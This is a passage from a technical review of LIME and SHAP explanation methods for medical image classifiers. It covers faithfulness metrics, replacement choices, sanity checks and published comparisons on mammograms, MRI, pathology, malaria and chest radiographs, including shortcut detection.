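Two reasonable tests can also contradict each other. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the score when the highlighted regions are hidden. Sufficiency is the drop when only those regions remain, so a low value is better. In the earlier example of a lesion in three superpixels, the score is 0.9 if all three are visible and 0.1 otherwise. An explanation that highlights only one of them has the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency,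 because the drop is 0.8 in both cases.

Shanklin and colleagues conclude that researchers have to justify their choice of test by the purpose of the explanation. Comprehensiveness fits better for finding out whether a prediction depends on a hospital's marker, because it measures how the prediction changes when the marker is removed.

### How the replacement affects faithfulness tests

Deletion and insertion hide regions, as LIME and SHAP do, so whatever replaces a hidden region may itself affect the score. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant color for deletion because classifiers can often infer the content of a small blurred region. For insertion they started from a blurred image, because a sharp-edged piece on a plain background can look like a new object.

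Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, measured how the replacement used for deleted patches affects deletion scores on a vision transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They tested Grad-CAM and several related methods, but not LIME or SHAP. With black patches, the best method had a deletion area of 0.346, where lower is better, and a random order had 0.355. When they instead blocked the patches inside the transformer, the best methods reached 0.336 and the random order 0.512. The black value was far outside the normal brightness range, so the black patches probably disrupted the classifier wherever they were placed. The top two methods also swapped ranks between replacements, but their confidence intervals overlapped, so this is less convincing than the near loss of the gap between the best method and the random order.

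Blücher and colleagues ranked several explanation methods on 100 photographs using 40 test setups, which combined five ways of replacing removed regions, four numbers of superpixels and two networks. Removing the most important regions first produced 17 different rankings across the setups, and removing the least important first produced 23. A researcher could often choose a setup that ranked a preferred method first.

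The researchers reduced the problem by subtracting the area for the first order from the area for the second. In the four-region example, this gap is 0.66 − 0.34 = 0.32. A random map has an average gap of 0 whatever the replacement. When the researchers used the gap, the 40 setups produced only 7 rankings, which differed mostly among the weaker methods. Brioso and colleagues used the same kind of gap for their CT scans.

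A method still has an advantage if it replaces pixels the same way the test does. When the test used classical inpainting, Shapley values calculated with inpainting had a gap of 0.47, compared with 0.40 for those calculated with a mean color. Both beat every other type of method in the benchmark, so the shared replacement did not explain their whole lead. But a difference of 0.07 could easily change whether LIME or SHAP scores higher.

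Da Silva's study replaced pixels differently in each method and each test. LIME hid regions with black, and SHAP used 200 tumor-free patches as references. The AOPC test filled pixels with the image's mean, and the insertion test started from a blurred image. It is hard to tell how much of the difference between the methods came from these choices.

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, by Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, examines tests that retrain the classifier on altered images. Such tests no longer measure the original classifier.

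### Why AOPC values differ between classifiers

Even a perfect explanation can get different AOPC values for different classifiers. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Normalized AOPC* with two classifiers that each compute a weighted sum of four inputs. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first classifier, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Hiding the inputs in the correct order, largest weight first, and leaving out the step where nothing is hidden gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second. The first value is lower only because that classifier spreads its evidence over more inputs.

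They propose rescaling AOPC by the lowest and highest values that any order could give:

$$\text{NAOPC}=\frac{\text{AOPC}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max}-\text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

Both classifiers then score 1. Trying every order is impractical with more than a few regions, so Edin and colleagues use beam search, which extends only the most promising orders at each step. With 64 superpixels and five orders kept at a time, this would take about 20,000 classifier runs per limit.

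The experiments on normalization used language models, not medical image classifiers. Normalization often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but it hardly changed the ranking of explanation methods for a single model. Normalization therefore matters more when comparing LIME on two hospitals' networks than when comparing LIME with SHAP on one network.

### Repeated runs and randomized weights

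The overlap between LIME and SHAP can be judged against the overlap between repeated runs of the same method with different random seeds, provided that the measure and cutoff stay the same. If two LIME maps of the same scan have a top-five overlap of only 0.6, an overlap of 0.55 between LIME and SHAP is weak evidence that the methods differ.

A stable map doesn't necessarily explain the classifier. An edge detector, for example, gives the same map every time without running the classifier. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested for this by replacing the network's learned weights with random ones and making the map again. They randomized all the layers at once, cumulatively layer by layer, or one layer at a time. If the map barely changes, it can't be explaining what the network learned. They measured the change with rank correlation and visual similarity.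 In a second test, they made maps for a network trained on shuffled labels.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method, failed the first test, which randomizes the model's weights, and behaved much like an edge detector. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), two gradient-based versions of SHAP did respond to randomized weights. Passing is only a minimum requirement, since a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

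When a test randomizes a network's weights, LIME and KernelSHAP keep the same superpixels, so the maps from before and after can look similar just because they share outlines. The randomized network may also give nearly the same score to every altered copy of the scan. The attributions are then tiny, but normalizing them would make them look large on the map. Comparing the attributions superpixel by superpixel before normalizing them is safer.

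### A protocol for a fair comparison

The following steps compare LIME and KernelSHAP on one set of scans while keeping other differences to a minimum.

1. Choose the main measure, the cutoff and the replacement in advance, and tune any settings on separate scans. In *MambaLIFT* (2026), for example, the researchers fixed the mean color as their main replacement for every method and later repeated the test with a blur.
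2. Explain the same class and the same score, either the probability or the logit, with both methods.
3. Divide each scan into superpixels once, and use them for both methods.
4. Use the same replacement for LIME, KernelSHAP and the faithfulness test. Then repeat everything with a second replacement.
5. Give both methods the same number of classifier runs, and try at least one larger budget. If the difference shrinks, some of it was sampling error.
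6. Repeat each explanation with about 10 random seeds, and report agreement within LIME, within KernelSHAP and between them.
7. Add a random ranking of the superpixels and an edge detector's output summed over the same superpixels. Run both baselines through every test.
8. Keep the signs, and compare superpixels rather than pixels. Report top-$n$ overlap with its chance level, and delete regions in both orders.
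9. Include wrong predictions and nearly blank maps, and report them separately as well. Calculate the difference between the methods for each patient before averaging, so that a patient with many scans doesn't count more than one with a single scan.

The Partition explainer divides the image into its own rectangles, and gradient-based SHAP scores single pixels, so neither can follow the third step. Summing their attributions within LIME's superpixels puts the maps in the same form, but any remaining difference may come from the rectangles or pixels originally scored or, for gradient-based SHAP, from the reference images.

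## What studies found when both methods explained the same scans

Researchers have applied both LIME and SHAP to mammograms, chest radiographs, brain MRI, CT scans, lymph node slides and blood smears. The two methods' maps usually overlap partly, and neither method consistently performs better. But none of the main studies reports giving both methods the same image regions and the same values to replace hidden ones, so differences in the results may come from those settings rather than the methods.

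### How much the maps overlap

The lowest measured overlap comes from mammograms. Rafferty and colleagues trained an eight-layer network to distinguish benign from malignant masses. It classified 54 of 56 test images correctly (96%), but only 49 of the 56 images set aside for tuning. For LIME, they set quickshift to produce many small superpixels and kept the six with the highest attributions. For SHAP, they ran KernelSHAP with default segmentation settings. They don't say what either method used to replace the hidden parts of an image.

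They then took as many top pixels from the SHAP map as the six LIME superpixels contained. On average, 24.7% of the pixels were in both selections (range 8.7% to 48.2%). They also ran RISE, which hides random patches of the image and scores each pixel by how high the classifier's score stays when that pixel is visible. Only 9.5% of the pixels were in all three selections.

The 24.7% figure is hard to judge because the study doesn't report how much of the image the six superpixels covered. If they covered 5%, 24.7% would be weak agreement but still above chance, while at 25% coverage it would be no better than chance. The superpixels were small, so the lower coverage is more likely.

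The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) over all pixels was 0.154 between the LIME and SHAP maps, and almost zero between RISE and either of them. The 0.154 is weaker evidence of disagreement than it looks, because the LIME maps had only two values, which limits how high tau can go. If the top six superpixels covered 5% of the image and a SHAP map ranked exactly the same pixels first, tau would still be only about 0.31 under the usual formula for ties.

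Overlap was much higher on lymph node slides. Da Silva explained three networks' predictions for 2,847 small patches in which pathologists had outlined tumor tissue. LIME used 10,000 altered copies with superpixels blacked out. One version of LIME averaged the maps from SLIC, Felzenszwalb's algorithm and quickshift, and another used squaregrid, which adds up maps from seven grids. The SHAP maps came from DeepExplainer. The table gives the average Dice coefficient between the marked areas.

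| Maps compared | Dice |
|---|---|
| Averaged LIME and SHAP | 0.67 |
| Squaregrid LIME and SHAP | 0.63 |
| Averaged LIME and squaregrid LIME | 0.65 |

On these patches, the two versions of LIME, which used different regions, agreed with each other about as much as either agreed with SHAP.

The result for malaria parasites was similar. *Explainable Deep Learning for Malaria Parasite Detection and Species Differentiation* (Bitew, Almaw and colleagues, 2026) used six networks together to identify the parasite species in 2,847 crops from 250 blood smear images. The study ran LIME with quickshift and only 100 altered copies, and DeepExplainer with 100 training crops as references, then compared the top quarter of the pixels. The average IoU between LIME and SHAP was 0.54, which corresponds to a Dice of about 0.70, and the rank correlation was 0.48.

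Two random selections of that size would have an IoU of about 0.14, so the agreement is well above chance. But each crop fits closely around one object, and two maps that marked the middle of every crop would overlap even more. However, Bitew and colleagues warn that 100 copies is a tenth of the usual number, so some of the disagreement may be random variation in LIME.

Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection*, compared LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on chest radiographs. They trained an InceptionV3 network on MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of radiographs and reports, to recognize five diseases or a healthy chest. For each of about 3,590 test radiographs, they compared the top pixels of each method's map at several cutoffs. Overlap was low at every cutoff, but they show it only in a chart. They also don't state which version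 of SHAP they used, how they divided the images into regions, or what replaced the hidden regions, so readers can't tell what caused the disagreement.

### How well the maps match the diseased region

Two studies of brain MRI gave very different answers. Blake and colleagues explained a ResNet50 network that detects tumors in single slices, using scans from 110 patients with low-grade gliomas, a slow-growing type of brain tumor. They kept the 1,252 slices in which the network correctly detected a tumor and excluded 118 in which it missed one. They ran LIME with its default mean-color fill and about 40 superpixels per slice, and the Owen-value version of SHAP with a blur. Each method could use up to 2,000 altered copies of a slice.

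SHAP's average Dice score against the radiologist's outline was 0.27, compared with 0.16 for LIME and 0.33 for Grad-CAM. But SHAP's maps averaged about 12 separate pieces, compared with 2.4 for LIME's. SHAP's pieces usually included the tumor, but a radiologist would have to check the others too. ReX, a method that one of the researchers had helped develop, scored highest, at 0.42.

The way Blake and colleagues drew the marked areas could also have affected the comparison. They used LIME's own mask, but built SHAP's by adding the highest-ranked pixels until the network again detected a tumor. They call the network "overly generous" in what it accepts, and a network that detects tumors on little evidence would end this process early. The network also sometimes treated eyeballs as signs of a tumor, and a faithful map of such a prediction would mark the eyes and score badly.

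*Transparent brain tumor detection using DenseNet169 and LIME* (Abraham, Palanisamy and Veerapu, 2025) reports an average IoU of 0.61 for LIME and 0.60 for DeepExplainer on 100 MRI scans with expert outlines. Chance could easily produce a difference of 0.01 on 100 scans. Grad-CAM again scored higher than both, at 0.68.

LIME's result in the study by Blake and colleagues converts to an IoU of about 0.09, roughly a seventh of the 0.61 in the study by Abraham and colleagues. The images may explain part of this gap. Abraham and colleagues mostly used contrast-enhanced scans of several tumor types, and contrast agents can make a tumor's border sharper and easier for superpixels to follow. Settings probably matter too. Blake and colleagues kept the defaults on purpose, whereas Abraham and colleagues don't describe their superpixels or the cutoff for counting a pixel as marked.

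On the lymph node patches, da Silva measured overlap with the pathologists' outlines, using only patches that the networks had classified correctly:

| Method | IoU, VGG19 | IoU, ResNet50 | IoU, EfficientNetB3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| SHAP | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| LIME, squaregrid | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

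SHAP falls between the two versions of LIME for every network. For EfficientNetB3, da Silva reports no significant difference between averaged LIME and SHAP (p = 0.31). This is hard to reconcile with the paper's confidence intervals, 0.484 to 0.496 for LIME and 0.453 to 0.467 for SHAP, because a gap of 0.03 should be easy to detect with well over 2,000 patches. However, both the test and the intervals treat the patches as independent, although many come from the same slides, so the intervals are too narrow.

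The outlines are also an imperfect target for this task. A patch counts as tumor only if there is tumor in its central 32 by 32 pixels, a ninth of its area, while the outlines include tumor anywhere in the patch. If the whole patch is tumor and a network uses only the center, which is enough to classify the patch, a faithful map would mark only the center and get an IoU of 0.11.

Da Silva also reports a rank correlation of 0.81 between how accurate a network was and how well its maps matched the outlines, and takes this as indirect evidence that the networks had learned real signs of disease. The calculation uses 15 combinations of network and method, but only three networks, so there are only three levels of accuracy. If accuracy and overlap were unrelated, the three networks would still rank in the same order on both one time in six. The five methods don't provide independent confirmation,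 because they all explain the same three networks. The figure also looks wrong, since recalculating it from the averages in the table above gives about 0.50.

When a patch consisted entirely of tumor, LIME's attributions were low, while those of SHAP and Grad-CAM++ stayed higher. Da Silva's explanation is that no region stands out from the others. Redundancy would have the same effect. If a patch has 30 superpixels, all tumor, and the network detects tumor as long as any one of them is visible, practically every altered copy gets the same high score, so LIME gives every superpixel an attribution near zero. Exact Shapley values would still have to add up to the whole rise in the score, so each superpixel would get a thirtieth of it. LIME hid the superpixels with black, so the low attributions can't be due to regions resembling their mean color.

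### What radiologists thought of the maps

Rafferty and colleagues asked two radiologists to score the maps of ten mammograms from 0 (completely different from the expert's opinion) to 3 (complete agreement). Neither gave a 3 to any map. Adding up the ten scores for each method gives these totals, out of a possible 30:

| Method | First radiologist | Second radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 4 | 4 |
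| SHAP | 6 | 7 |
| RISE | 11 | 4 |

The study concludes that RISE did best, probably because it scores pixels instead of superpixels, but only the first radiologist's scores ranked it first. The second radiologist's scores put SHAP first and RISE level with LIME. Both radiologists preferred SHAP to LIME, but by only two or three points over ten images. The difference was clearest on the five malignant images, where the two radiologists together gave SHAP seven points and LIME one.

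The radiologists objected to all three methods for the same reasons. The maps marked fragments of the tumor along with many irrelevant areas. They also didn't reflect the signs that radiologists use, such as the shape and margin of a mass, and a map of regions can't express most of these signs.

All three methods also marked the black background on the same mammograms, usually those with an irregular breast shape. This agreement is some evidence that the network used the background. Rafferty and colleagues assumed that the explanation methods were at fault because the network was accurate, but an accurate network can still use the background, for instance by responding to the outline of the breast.

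In the chest radiograph study, a radiologist with more than ten years of experience used a similar scale to rate maps of 40 radiographs with lung cancer and 20 healthy ones. Most LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM maps scored 0, and the maps often marked clear lung or areas outside the lungs. On one radiograph with an obvious mass near the center of the chest, LIME and Grad-CAM scored 0 and SHAP scored 1.

These ratings come from one person, and it isn't obvious what a good map of a healthy chest would look like, since there is no lesion to mark. Some of the poor ratings may also be due to the network itself. Rafferty and colleagues give its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, as 0.74 in one place and 0.63 in another. With either score, many of its predictions could lack a sound basis in the image.

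They also compared the maps with radiologists' boxes on 921 radiographs from VinDr-CXR, the Vietnamese collection used in the superpixel comparison described earlier. They measured the share of each box that a map's top pixels covered, and found that all three methods often missed the relevant area. This measure limits the score for large findings. If the box around an enlarged heart covers 15% of the image, the top 5% of pixels in even a perfect map can cover at most a third of the box.

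### Which maps predict the classifier's behavior

SHAP did better than LIME in da Silva's faithfulness tests. The figures are averages over the three networks.

| Method | AOPC (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| LIME, averaged | 0.53 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| LIME, squaregrid | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.28 |
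| Grad-CAM | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.32 |

Da Silva attributes SHAP's lead to the Shapley axioms and to DeepExplainer's access to the inside of the network. The axioms are a weak explanation, because DeepExplainer only approximates Shapley values, and Grad-CAM++ also beat LIME without satisfying the axioms. Access to the network may have helped, though plain Grad-CAM also has it and came last. The tests changed individual pixels, which may also have favored DeepExplainer, because it ranks pixels individually while LIME's pixel ranking contains many ties.

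A different test on CT scans favored LIME. *SMILE* (2026) introduces a classifier with built-in explanations and compares it with LIME and SHAP, both applied to a similar classifier without them. In the sufficiency test, the researchers kept only the regions that a map marked as important and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell, where a smaller fall is better. It fell by 36.4% with LIME's regions and 48.1% with SHAP's.

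SHAP was more stable than LIME on the same scans. The largest change in the map after a small change in the input was 0.37 for SHAP and 0.48 for LIME, but this result alone doesn't show that SHAP is better overall.

Faithfulness and localization can also conflict. *A denoising autoencoder–enhanced ResNet 50 framework for explainable brain tumor classification* compares LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM on brain MRI. LIME was slightly more faithful than Grad-CAM, because removing the regions it marked lowered the score more. But LIME and SHAP maps were often scattered over healthy tissue. Grad-CAM's maps were the most concentrated on the tumor, and the researchers preferred them. If the network uses evidence outside the tumor, the scattered maps may be more accurate.

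### Whether overlapping maps indicate a correct prediction

Da Silva suggests showing pathologists high-confidence zones, meaning the areas that at least two of three methods mark. Bitew and colleagues tested a related idea on images of malaria parasites. They counted how many of the three methods "supported" each prediction and compared that count with how often the predictions were right.

| Methods in support | Crops | Correct predictions |
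|---|---|---|
| None | 251 | 73.8% |
| One | 612 | 81.0% |
| Two | 1,272 | 84.4% |
| Three | 712 | 89.5% |

This looks like a useful warning signal, but it depends on a box that an expert has drawn around the parasite. A method supported a prediction if its map had an IoU of at least 0.50 with that box, whether or not the methods' maps agreed with each other. A new patient's image wouldn't have a box unless an expert had already looked at the parasite. The pattern also isn't uniform, since predictions supported only by LIME and SHAP were right 78.8% of the time, less often than those supported by just one method.

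The researchers had trained the networks on 1,708 of the crops in the table. On 60 images they had kept out of training, predictions that at least two methods supported were still 7.3 percentage points more accurate than the rest (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 11.8). Adding the number of supporting methods to the networks' own confidence improved the separation of right from wrong predictions only slightly, from 0.812 to 0.836 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

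The counts raise a further doubt. The collection contained 412 background crops, which have no parasite region for a map to match. All of them should therefore be in the group without support, but that group has only 251 crops. Bitew and colleagues describe the study as a pilot and say nobody should use it for clinical decisions.

### How long the methods take

Da Silva timed each method on an Nvidia A100, a data-center processor. A lymph node slide contains between 10,000 and 50,000 patches, and the last column shows the projected time for a slide with 10,000.

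| Method | Seconds per patch | Time for 10,000 patches |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.04 | 7 minutes |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.06 | 10 minutes |
| LIME, squaregrid | 8.3 | 23 hours |
| SHAP (DeepExplainer) | 14.2 | 39 hours |
| LIME, averaged | 31.7 | 88 hours |

At these speeds, neither LIME nor SHAP is practical for every patch of every slide, but both could explain a few patches that a pathologist selects. Grad-CAM++ could process whole slides overnight.

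Whether LIME or SHAP is faster in this table depends heavily on the settings. The averaged version runs LIME with three superpixel algorithms, and da Silva used ten times the default number of copies. If the time is proportional to the number of classifier runs, and each algorithm had its own 10,000 copies, a single LIME run with the default 1,000 copies would take about one second. That would make LIME much faster than SHAP, though less stable. SHAP would also be faster with fewer than the 200 reference patches da Silva used.

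### Why the results don't add up to a ranking

The table below puts the main results side by side. The last column gives LIME's result first and SHAP's second.

| Scans | Study and classifier | LIME regions and replacement | SHAP version | Overlap of LIME and SHAP | Match with experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 mammograms | Rafferty and colleagues, eight-layer network | Quickshift, replacement not stated | KernelSHAP | 24.7% of top pixels | Radiologists' scores on 10 images: 8 and 13 out of 60 |
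| 1,252 brain MRI slices | Blake and colleagues, ResNet50 | About 40 superpixels, mean color | Owen values with a blur | Not reported | Dice 0.16 and 0.27 |
| 100 brain MRI scans | Abraham and colleagues, DenseNet169 | Not stated | DeepExplainer | Not reported | IoU 0.61 and 0.60 |
| 2,847 lymph node patches | da Silva, three networks | Average of three algorithms, black | DeepExplainer | Dice 0.67 | IoU 0.49 and 0.46 (EfficientNetB3) |
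| About 3,590 chest radiographs, plus 921 with boxes | Rafferty and colleagues, InceptionV3 | Not stated | Not stated | Low, shown only in a chart | One radiologist's scores on 60 images: mostly 0 for both |
| 2,847 malaria crops | Bitew and colleagues, six networks | Quickshift, replacement not stated | DeepExplainer | IoU 0.54 | Not reported separately |

Much of the variation in the last two columns probably comes from differences in target size. Suppose a map marks a quarter of the image and includes the whole lesion. Its IoU is 1 if the lesion also covers a quarter of the image, but only 0.08 if the lesion covers 2%. A malaria parasite fills much of its crop, and tumor can fill an entire lymph node patch. A mass on a mammogram or a nodule on a radiograph is usually far smaller, so low scores on those images don't mean LIME and SHAP explain the classifiers any worse.

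The version of SHAP matters too. Blake and colleagues got scattered pieces using Owen values with a single blur size, which doesn't show how DeepExplainer would have done on the same slices. Likewise, DeepExplainer's lead in da Silva's faithfulness tests is no reason to expect the same from KernelSHAP, which works on regions and has no access to the network's internals.

Whether LIME outperforms SHAP can depend on the superpixels LIME uses. On the lymph node patches, LIME did better than SHAP with averaged superpixels but worse with squaregrid. Schallner and colleagues found even larger differences between superpixel algorithms on single malaria cells, although the highest scores they reported are hard to believe.

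The type of image probably matters too, but these studies can't isolate its effect. Slides and smears are in color, which helps superpixel algorithms. But the two brain MRI studies differ from each other more than either differs from the lymph node study.

A ranking that holds throughout one study may not hold in another. In da Silva's study, the five methods ranked in the same order by overlap with the outlines for all three networks. On brain MRI, SHAP beat LIME in one study and tied with it in another. Elangovan and Ting note that rankings were also unreliable in LATEC, a benchmark that tested 17 attribution methods with 20 measures, because the measures conflicted.

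## Whether the maps reveal wrong predictions and shortcuts

Hospitals that show an attribution map beside each prediction usually hope that a strange-looking map will reveal a wrong prediction. In the malaria study by Bitew and colleagues, predictions were right more often when the maps matched the box an expert had drawn, but a new patient's scan has no box. Chapagai and colleagues looked for a warning sign that software could calculate without an expert's box.

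### A test on three groups of patients

Two networks, the convolutional DenseNet-121 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16, classified 25,554 radiographs. The radiographs came from Stanford, two hospitals in Hanoi, and the NIH Clinical Center, which was also the source of the training images. Each network made 303,768 yes-or-no decisions, one for each of up to 12 findings per radiograph. The main analysis covered the flags, which are the findings that a network called positive.

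The warning sign was anatomical enrichment, which measures how strongly a map concentrates on the chest:

$$E=\frac{\sum_{u\in R}L(u)\,\big/\,\sum_{u\in\Omega}L(u)}{|R|\,/\,|\Omega|}$$

Here $L(u)$ is the positive attribution of pixel $u$, $\Omega$ is the whole image, and $R$ is a region that software draws around the lungs and heart. If $R$ covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5. Attribution spread evenly over the image gives 1, and a map that marks only a hospital's label in the corner gives 0.

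If sensible maps accompanied correct predictions, correct flags would have higher enrichment than wrong ones. The researchers measured this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag has higher enrichment than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 means that enrichment does no better than chance at separating the two.

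LIME divided each radiograph into quickshift superpixels and made 1,000 altered copies, replacing some superpixels with zeros. SHAP used expected gradients with 50 NIH radiographs as references and 100 samples per map. Both methods are slow, so the researchers ran them only on the flags from up to 500 radiographs per site. They compared enrichment with the network's confidence, measured as the distance between the logit and the threshold for a positive finding.

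| Signal | NIH | Stanford | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, LIME enrichment | 0.496 | 0.411 | 0.600 |
| DenseNet-121, SHAP enrichment | 0.454 | shown only in a chart | 0.556 |
| DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM enrichment | 0.484 | 0.487 | 0.618 |
| DenseNet-121, confidence | 0.646 | 0.607 | 0.685 |
| ViT-B/16, LIME and SHAP enrichment | 0.470 to 0.544 | 0.470 to 0.544 | 0.470 to 0.544 |
| ViT-B/16, confidence | 0.660 | 0.656 | 0.681 |

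The Grad-CAM and confidence figures cover all flags, so the comparison with LIME and SHAP isn't exact, but the gap is large at most sites. Confidence was a modest signal of whether a flag was correct at every site, while LIME and SHAP enrichment were mostly close to useless. For DenseNet-121 at Stanford, the LIME map concentrated more on the chest for the wrong flag in about 59% of pairs of one correct and one wrong flag. The 95% confidence interval for the AUROC (0.359 to 0.460) is entirely below 0.5, the value expected by chance.

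Enrichment is a crude measure because a map gets a full score even if it highlights the wrong lung or a drainage tube. The study therefore rules out only one simple check, and a finer measure might do better. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that disagreement between explanation methods might behave differently, but they didn't test this.

The SHAP maps from Stanford and Hanoi are also harder to interpret because their reference images came from the NIH, so the maps partly reflect how the hospitals' images differ. For example, in most of the Stanford radiographs with a recorded view, the X-ray beam entered from the front, whereas in most NIH radiographs it entered from the back.

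### Why the signal reversed between hospitals

For DenseNet-121, SHAP enrichment was slightly higher for wrong flags at the NIH and slightly higher for correct flags in Hanoi. LIME enrichment was unrelated to whether a flag was correct at the NIH, but positively related in Hanoi. The researchers think much of this change came from the mix of findings at each hospital, because Grad-CAM enrichment was close to chance at both when each finding was considered separately.

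Suppose every flag for an enlarged heart has an enrichment of 1.9 and every flag for infiltration, a hazy patch in the lung, has 1.4, whether the flag is right or wrong. Each hospital has 100 flags of each kind. At the first hospital, 30 of the heart flags and 50 of the infiltration flags are right, so the AUROC of enrichment is 0.40. At the second, 80 of the heart flags and 20 of the infiltration flags are right, so the AUROC is 0.80. Enrichment looks misleading at the first hospital and excellent at the second, even though it contains no information about whether a particular heart flag is right.

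Label quality may also have contributed. The NIH labels came from the text of reports, while panels of radiologists labeled the other two collections. Some NIH flags counted as wrong may be real findings that the report didn't mention, and the maps for those flags would mark the chest.

### What the researchers tested only with Grad-CAM

Chapagai and colleagues tested whether Grad-CAM enrichment, a weak signal on its own, could improve an error detector that used stronger signals. They trained the detector on NIH patients, using the network's confidence and how much its output changed when they mirrored the radiograph. For DenseNet-121, adding enrichment changed the detector's AUROC by +0.002 at the NIH, −0.009 at Stanford and −0.023 in Hanoi. Across both networks and all sites, the confidence intervals ruled out any gain above 0.011.

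The reversal caused the loss in Hanoi. At the NIH, the detector had learned to treat high enrichment as a slight sign of error, which was wrong for Hanoi. Retraining on labeled Hanoi radiographs corrected the rule but didn't clearly improve detection. The researchers didn't repeat this experiment with LIME or SHAP, but both methods' results for DenseNet-121 shifted in the same direction and would probably cause the same problem.

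Confidence was more useful than Grad-CAM enrichment for filtering out false alarms. In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet-121's flags were false alarms. Keeping only the more confident half of the flags lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. At the NIH, selecting by enrichment was worse than keeping every flag.

The study also used only Grad-CAM for its comparison with radiologists, its measurements of how enrichment shifted between hospitals, and its test with randomized weights. These results don't show how LIME or SHAP would have performed.

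The mathematics of Grad-CAM helps explain why maps of errors look normal. In a network like DenseNet-121, the full map, before negative values are removed, adds up to the logit minus a constant, multiplied by the number of cells in the map. The map therefore shows where the evidence behind the score lies, but doesn't independently check whether the score is right. The same is true of SHAP, whose attributions must also add up to a fixed total. A confident false alarm needs strong evidence for the finding, and that evidence is usually somewhere in the chest, as it is for a correct detection.

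LIME and SHAP also agreed to different degrees on the two networks. On the transformer, their enrichment values had a rank correlation of 0.51 to 0.62, depending on the site, while Grad-CAM correlated poorly with both. On DenseNet-121, SHAP and Grad-CAM agreed well (0.66 to 0.79), but LIME correlated only weakly with either (0.06 to 0.45). These correlations compare one number per map, so two maps that marked opposite lungs could still count as agreeing. Still, a hospital that replaces a convolutional network with a transformer can't assume LIME and SHAP will agree to the same degree as before.

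### Dark corners on photographs of moles

LIME and SHAP maps are more promising for finding shortcuts than for catching individual errors, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut may do so on thousands of scans. One map that shows the shortcut could be enough to prompt an investigation.

Young, Booth and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neural network or dermatologist?*, trained 30 versions of Google's Inception network to tell melanoma from harmless moles. They used 6,017 magnified skin photographs, 614 of which showed melanoma, and set aside 200 of each kind for testing. The models' average AUROC was 0.85, compared with about 0.79 for dermatologists in an earlier study.

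Some of the KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM maps made for a random selection of the networks highlighted the dark corners of the photograph. In one example, a network with an AUROC of 0.85 correctly identified a melanoma with 0.999 confidence. Another network with the same AUROC called the same lesion a harmless mole with 0.996 confidence, and its maps highlighted the corners.

There is good evidence that the maps can give people reason to suspect a model when its accuracy figures don't. Young and colleagues ran KernelSHAP twice on the same network and photograph, and the two maps had an average structural similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical. Maps from three networks with the same AUROC differed by about 20% on this scale, so random sampling probably doesn't explain most of the difference between networks.

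But the only evidence for the shortcut is a few pictures. Young and colleagues don't report how many maps marked the corners, and they didn't fill the corners with skin to see whether the prediction changed. They also found that most of the maps had no clear clinical meaning.

Under one proposed rule, a map on the lesion doesn't justify a prediction, but a map on a clearly irrelevant area could be a reason to ignore it. The second half sounds sensible and may work for maps that highlight dark corners. On chest radiographs, it would seldom apply to DenseNet-121. More than half of the model's flags at the NIH were wrong, but fewer than 3% of its flags had Grad-CAM maps less concentrated on the chest than an evenly spread map would be.

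### Shortcuts planted in chest radiographs

Researchers can measure detection properly if they plant the shortcut themselves. Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023), in *Right for the Wrong Reason*, did this with the Stanford collection CheXpert and the diagnosis of an enlarged heart. They added one of three artificial signals to some of the positive radiographs and left the negative ones alone:

- a hospital tag in the lower left corner
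- bright vertical lines, like those that foreign material in the X-ray machine can cause
- a slanted obstruction across the lower part of the image

The signal appeared in 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 100% of the positive radiographs, with the same share in the training and test images. A ResNet50's AUROC rose with this share and came close to 1 at 100%. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have thought the shortcut improved the classifier.

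To score the maps, the researchers calculated how much of the planted signal fell within the top 10% of a map's pixels. If $C$ is the set of pixels that the signal covers and $T$ is the top tenth of the map, the score is

$$\text{confounder sensitivity}=\frac{|T\cap C|}{|C|}$$

A random map would score about 0.10. The test included only images on which the signal changed the prediction, so the classifier was known to depend on it. The test also checked whether the map changed when the signal was removed.

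SHAP's Partition explainer did best among the five post hoc methods, which included LIME, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation. It was extremely good at finding the tag but struggled with the bright lines. Sun and colleagues attribute its success with the tag to the tag's small size, which lets a single SHAP region cover it completely. A long thin line crosses many of the explainer's rectangles, so each one contains only a small piece of the line surrounded by ordinary chest.

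LIME may have had a different problem with the lines. The study used the default settings, which fill each hidden superpixel with its mean color. If quickshift put a bright line in its own superpixel, this fill would have left the line almost unchanged.

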